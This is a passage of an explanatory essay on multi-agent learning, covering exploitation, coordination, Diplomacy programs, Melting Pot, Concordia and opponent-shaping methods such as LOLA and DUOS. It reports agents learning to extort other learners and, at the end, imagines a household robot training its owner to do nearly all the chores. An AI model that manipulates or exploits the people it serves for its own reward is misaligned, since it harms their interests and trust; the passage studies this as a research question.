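A player can compromise by choosing paper with probability $\varepsilon$ and playing the equilibrium strategy the rest of the time. This gains an average of $0.25\varepsilon$ per round if the opponent keeps the habit and loses an average of $\varepsilon$ if the opponent always plays scissors. If those are the only two possibilities, exploiting the habit raises the player's expected payoff only when the habit is more than 80% likely to continue.

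A player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match. If a poker opponent folds an unbeatable hand, for example, an equilibrium player earns more than that value and can risk the surplus on exploiting the opponent. The surplus must come from the opponent's mistakes, not from lucky cards. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player never builds up a surplus because every throw does equally well against equilibrium play.

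### Acting before the others' intentions are clear

A policy for every kind of problem would have to infer what its partners and opponents are like, including what they want, and act sensibly before it knows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the cooking game Overcooked. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes may earn nothing, so even a skilled cook can ruin a soup by adding an onion if it doesn't notice that its partner is making tomato soup.

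Zhang and colleagues' agent shows that a network can learn some of this inference. The researchers could estimate how skilled the agent's partner was from the agent's internal state, and the agent predicted the partner's movements much better than chance. Removing the prediction task lowered the agent's cross-play scores.

Inference alone isn't enough. In a repeated version of the coordination game, an agent could copy its partner's last choice. If the partner picks the same side 99.3% of the time, the agent would match it 98.6% of the time from the second round onwards, as if the two had trained together. But if two such agents start on different sides, they swap sides every round and never match.

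A better rule is to repeat the last choice after a match and toss a coin after a mismatch. Two agents that follow this rule fail once on average before their first match and then match every time. The rule works equally well with a partner who always chooses the same side.

The agent does badly against a rival who wants to avoid a match. After every match, the rival knows what the agent will do next and chooses the other side, so in the long run they match in only a third of rounds. If the agent chose at random, they would match in half. If the agent had to commit to one rule forever, it should try to coordinate, rather than choose at random, whenever the other player is more than 25% likely to be a partner.

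With memory, the agent can do better. A partner following the same rule never abandons a match, so the first time the other player does, the agent can conclude that it faces a rival and choose at random from then on. The rival can exploit it only once, and the agent loses half a point on average. This works because there are only a few kinds of player to tell apart. In a real kitchen nobody can list every kind, so the agent has to rely on its experience with the partners it met in training, and it may misjudge a person who resembles none of them.

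## Why are games of partly shared interests harder?

A policy can do badly even with a partner it trained with. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) settled close to an equilibrium, as it should. But both players defect at that equilibrium, so they earned about 1 point each instead of the 3 they would each have earned by cooperating.

Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating with such a player loses at most 2 points now and gains at least 3 in the next round. If the chance of another round is always at least two thirds, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium and earn 3 points per round. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and ordinary learners usually end up defecting. A player who starts out choosing at random does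 not reward cooperation, so the other learns to defect, and once both defect, neither has a reason to change.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad. Cooperative games can have bad equilibria too, but their agents agree on which outcome is best. In the earlier game of Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. Total reward is highest when both swerve and get 6 each, but this is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 7 by going straight. A researcher who measures total reward will therefore prefer an outcome that NashConv penalizes.

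A policy's success also depends on the population it meets. If a fraction $p$ of drivers go straight, going straight earns $7(1-p)$ on average and swerving earns $6-4p$. Going straight is better when fewer than a third of drivers do it and worse when more do. A score for "always go straight" therefore means little without a description of the other drivers.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

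Diplomacy has all of these difficulties on a large scale. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players almost always need such help to win, although only one player can win. If the game ends in a draw, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all seven squares. The scores add up to 1, so the game is formally zero-sum, but any two players can still gain together at the expense of the others.

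Most research on Diplomacy uses the *no-press* version, in which players communicate only through their moves. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program, DORA, to play this version without using any human games. A player often has more than 10<sup>20</sup> possible actions per turn, so DORA uses a network to propose a small set of promising ones. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among them with a regret-based method and trains its networks towards the result.

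The first test of DORA used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is an ordinary zero-sum game. DORA averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. It was still exploitable, since a program trained to beat it won about 90% of the time.

In the seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, one copy of DORA scored only 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games. Weakness alone does not explain this, since one SearchBot scored just 1.1% against six copies of DORA. DORA programs from two separate training runs also did badly against each other. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped.

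We would expect these results if each run had found a different equilibrium. That would do no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, but with more players, an equilibrium policy can fail when the other players follow a different equilibrium.

Suppose three players each name one of the others. Two players who name each other split a prize of 1, and if no two do, each player gets a third. An alliance between A and B is an equilibrium, and so is one between B and C. If A comes from a training run that settled on the first alliance, and B and C come from a run that settled on the second, A gets nothing even though all three follow equilibrium policies. Diplomacy contains many choices like this, because an order to support an attack works only if it matches the attack exactly.

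### Staying close to human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, repaired the method by penalising departures from human play. They first trained a network to imitate human games. Write $\tau$ for its policy and $q(a)$ for the estimated value of action $a$. Their new program, Diplodocus, assumes that each player chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

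$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \tau)$$

This is MMD's penalty with human play as the magnet. Suppose people choose the first of two moves 90% of the time, but the second is worth 0.01 more. A player with $\lambda = 0.1$ still picks the first move 89% of the time, whereas a player with $\lambda = 0.0001$ almost always picks the second. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have values of $\lambda$ between these two, but after the opening turn it chooses its own moves with $\lambda = 0.0001$. So it pursues its own score almost without restriction, while expecting the others to play roughly like people.

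The researchers organised 200 games, each with one program and six anonymous human players. The table also shows how the programs did against a mixed population of other programs.

| Program | Training | Score against programs | Score against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, but assuming some players feel almost no penalty | 29% | 26% |
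| BRBot | Best response to the imitation network | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Self-play starting from networks trained on human games | 15% | Not tested |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 13% |

The scores against people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so they clearly separate Diplodocus from DORA but not from BRBot or the best human players. DNVI's score shows that starting from human play is not enough, because self-play then drifts away from it.

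Cicero extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Meta built it by combining this kind of planning with a language model, and reported human-level play in *Science* in 2022.

The need for human data counts against the hope that self-play could master every game from the rules alone. Specialised algorithms face the same limit, because the missing information concerns the other players and no method could work it out from the rules. For example, Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent that learned to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not invent English. The learning rule remains general. Bakhtin and colleagues also proved that in two-player zero-sum games their planning method converges to an equilibrium of the penalised game, even with the pull toward human play.

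The stronger objection is practical, since the necessary human data may not exist. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) used more than 150,000 human games, but nobody has a comparable record of how a particular family shares its housework. Language models may reduce this need because they have already learned many human conventions from text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no special training. A model with 24 billion weights could reliably complete matches, though larger models played better. Such a model doesn't need data from the game in question, though it still depends on human data.

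### Joining an unfamiliar society

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) tests whether this problem arises in other games as well. It uses 21 simulated worlds for 2 to 16 players, including competitive, cooperative and mixed-motive ones. Agents can train in a world for any length of time, but they meet the test's "background" players only at the end. The trained agents are the majority in *resident* tests, where they must cope with a few newcomers, and the minority in *visitor* tests, where they must fit in with the others' customs. Another test fills the world with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

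The researchers trained three learning methods: A3C and V-MPO, which are also standard for solo problems, and OPRE, which was designed for several agents. V-MPO had the highest average score, mainly because it did better in competitive worlds. In mixed-motive worlds, all three scored about the same, so OPRE's specialised design gave no clear advantage there. In the cooking worlds, none of them did better than random play, even with the partners they had trained with.

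Leibo and colleagues also trained a *prosocial* version of each method, in which each agent receives the group's average reward. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones, even though sharing rewards might be expected to solve the prisoner's dilemma. One world was based on the stag hunt, where hunting together earns the highest reward but a lone hunter gets nothing. There, two of the prosocial methods did as well as their selfish versions in training, but scored much closer to random play with unfamiliar players, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them.

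The opposite happened in Clean Up, where players must sometimes leave their berries to clean a shared river. Only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. Even agents trained directly on the test, meant to show how high a score was possible, failed because each maximised its own reward. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a successful agent will have to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour depending on the circumstances.

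Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, applied the same idea to language models. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a "game master" decides what happens. In a 2024 contest, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose a pub, but each has a favourite.
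- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

The teams could practise on published scenarios, but the organisers tested the agents on new ones, in both resident and visitor settings. Some scenarios included uncooperative players to see whether the agents would be exploited.

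The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario (0) to the highest (1). Only five were significantly better than a simple "rational" baseline agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The agents often lost track of their goals, got distracted or made selfish choices. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion.

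These scores are weak evidence of how well the language models of late 2026 would do. Every team had to use Gemma 2, a model with only 9 billion weights, so that the contest would compare the designs built around it. The model sometimes produced meaningless output. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios.

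### Taking account of the other's learning

A player who learns to reward cooperation can teach the other player to cooperate. Ordinary policy-gradient methods miss this opportunity because they treat the other player's policy as fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that includes the other player's next learning step in the calculation. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two players' policy parameters and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards, LOLA moves the first player's policy in the direction

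$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 \;+\; \eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

where $\eta$ is the other player's assumed step size. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies the effect of the other's policy on the first player's reward by the first player's influence on what the other learns. In the repeated dilemma, it favours answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, because the other player then learns to cooperate.

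Foerster and colleagues used a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round. LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in most cases they did so by playing tit-for-tat.

LOLA also helps in at least one zero-sum game. In repeated matching pennies, its policies reached the equilibrium in 98.8% of cases, while ordinary learners' policies never did. One can see why in the single-round game, where the extra term always pushes a player's log-odds back towards zero, much as MMD's magnet does. But LOLA was only average in a matching-pennies tournament against other learning methods. In a solo problem there is no other player to influence, so the extra term vanishes and LOLA becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method.

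LOLA's weakness is that it needs the other player's rewards and policy, and assumes that player will take an ordinary gradient step. In a coin-collecting game, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they knew each other's policies, but only about 60% when they had to estimate them. *COLA* (2022) adds that LOLA is inconsistent when two LOLA agents play each other, because each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner.

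Meulemans and colleagues removed these requirements by letting an agent observe many games in a row while the other players learn. The agent can then discover by trial and error how its behaviour affects their learning. Against ordinary learners, it learned *extortion*, which means rewarding the other player just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the benefit. When two such agents played each other, they pressured each other into cooperating.

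Learning-aware agents reached cooperation only in groups that also included ordinary learners. When every agent was learning-aware, the group remained stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in such a group no longer see anyone learn from one game to the next, so they don't learn that defecting now will make others less cooperative later.

### Is variety enough?

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that special methods are unnecessary. They trained agents with memory on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against players with fixed, randomly chosen policies, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told the agent which kind of player it faced.

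To do well against so many policies, an agent has to work out what the other player is like and adapt during the game. But an agent that adapts can be extorted, just as an ordinary learner can. So the learning agents began to extort one another, and the mutual pressure led to cooperation. This happened even with A2C, an ordinary policy-gradient method. When the researchers removed the fixed players, or told the agents who they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

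A more direct approach is to have a computer search for a suitable learning rule, as DiscoRL did for solo problems. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DUOS, a network trained to update an agent's policy after each match using only the agent's own payoffs and what it saw during play. In training, DUOS played copies of itself, ordinary learners and players that almost always chose the same action, and later also opponents trained to exploit it.

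DUOS came first in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. This is possible because a player who wins 2.10 to 1.30 earns less than one who draws 3 to 3. DUOS beat every opponent in matching pennies. The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma also worked in two new games, finishing third in Chicken and fifth in the stag hunt. But in the more complex coin game, the search found a rule that was almost the same as a plain policy gradient, and that rule came third out of five.

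| Method | What it assumes about the others | Evidence from zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Known or estimated policies, known rewards, ordinary gradient steps | Reaches equilibrium in matching pennies, but only average in a tournament |
| Meulemans and colleagues' method | No access to policies or rewards, but ordinary learners must be present in training | None; the main tests are social dilemmas |
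| Weis and colleagues' method | No particular learning rule, but training needs a varied set of players | None; the main test is the prisoner's dilemma |
| DUOS | No access to policies or rewards, but training needs a chosen mix of opponents | Beats every opponent in matching pennies |

None of these papers reports tests on solo problems. Weis and colleagues' approach should lose little performance there, since A2C is a standard solo method. It may be riskier in zero-sum games, because an opponent can exploit an agent's readiness to adapt. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that language models can do this to another learner, in matching pennies as well as in mixed-motive games.

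If Weis and colleagues' result holds more widely, mixed-motive games need no learning rule of their own, which would greatly strengthen the case for a universal algorithm. But varied partners are easy to create for the prisoner's dilemma, because random choices of five probabilities cover most simple ways of playing it. Random players would be of little use in Diplomacy. In one situation that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, exactly two of Austria's possible actions would break a strong French position, and a random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries. A programmer would need another source of sensible and varied partners, perhaps human games or language models.

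People who think mixed motives need a separate goal can also point to how these agents treat weaker learners. By the end of its matches with an ordinary learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16% of rounds but had taught the other player to cooperate in 93%. It almost always cooperated with a copy of itself. A household robot that learned this way might share the washing-up fairly with another robot of the same model but train its owner to do nearly all of it. Judged only by its own reward, the robot would have learned perfectly. More varied partners might make a special learning rule unnecessary, but someone would still have to decide how much the owner's interests count.
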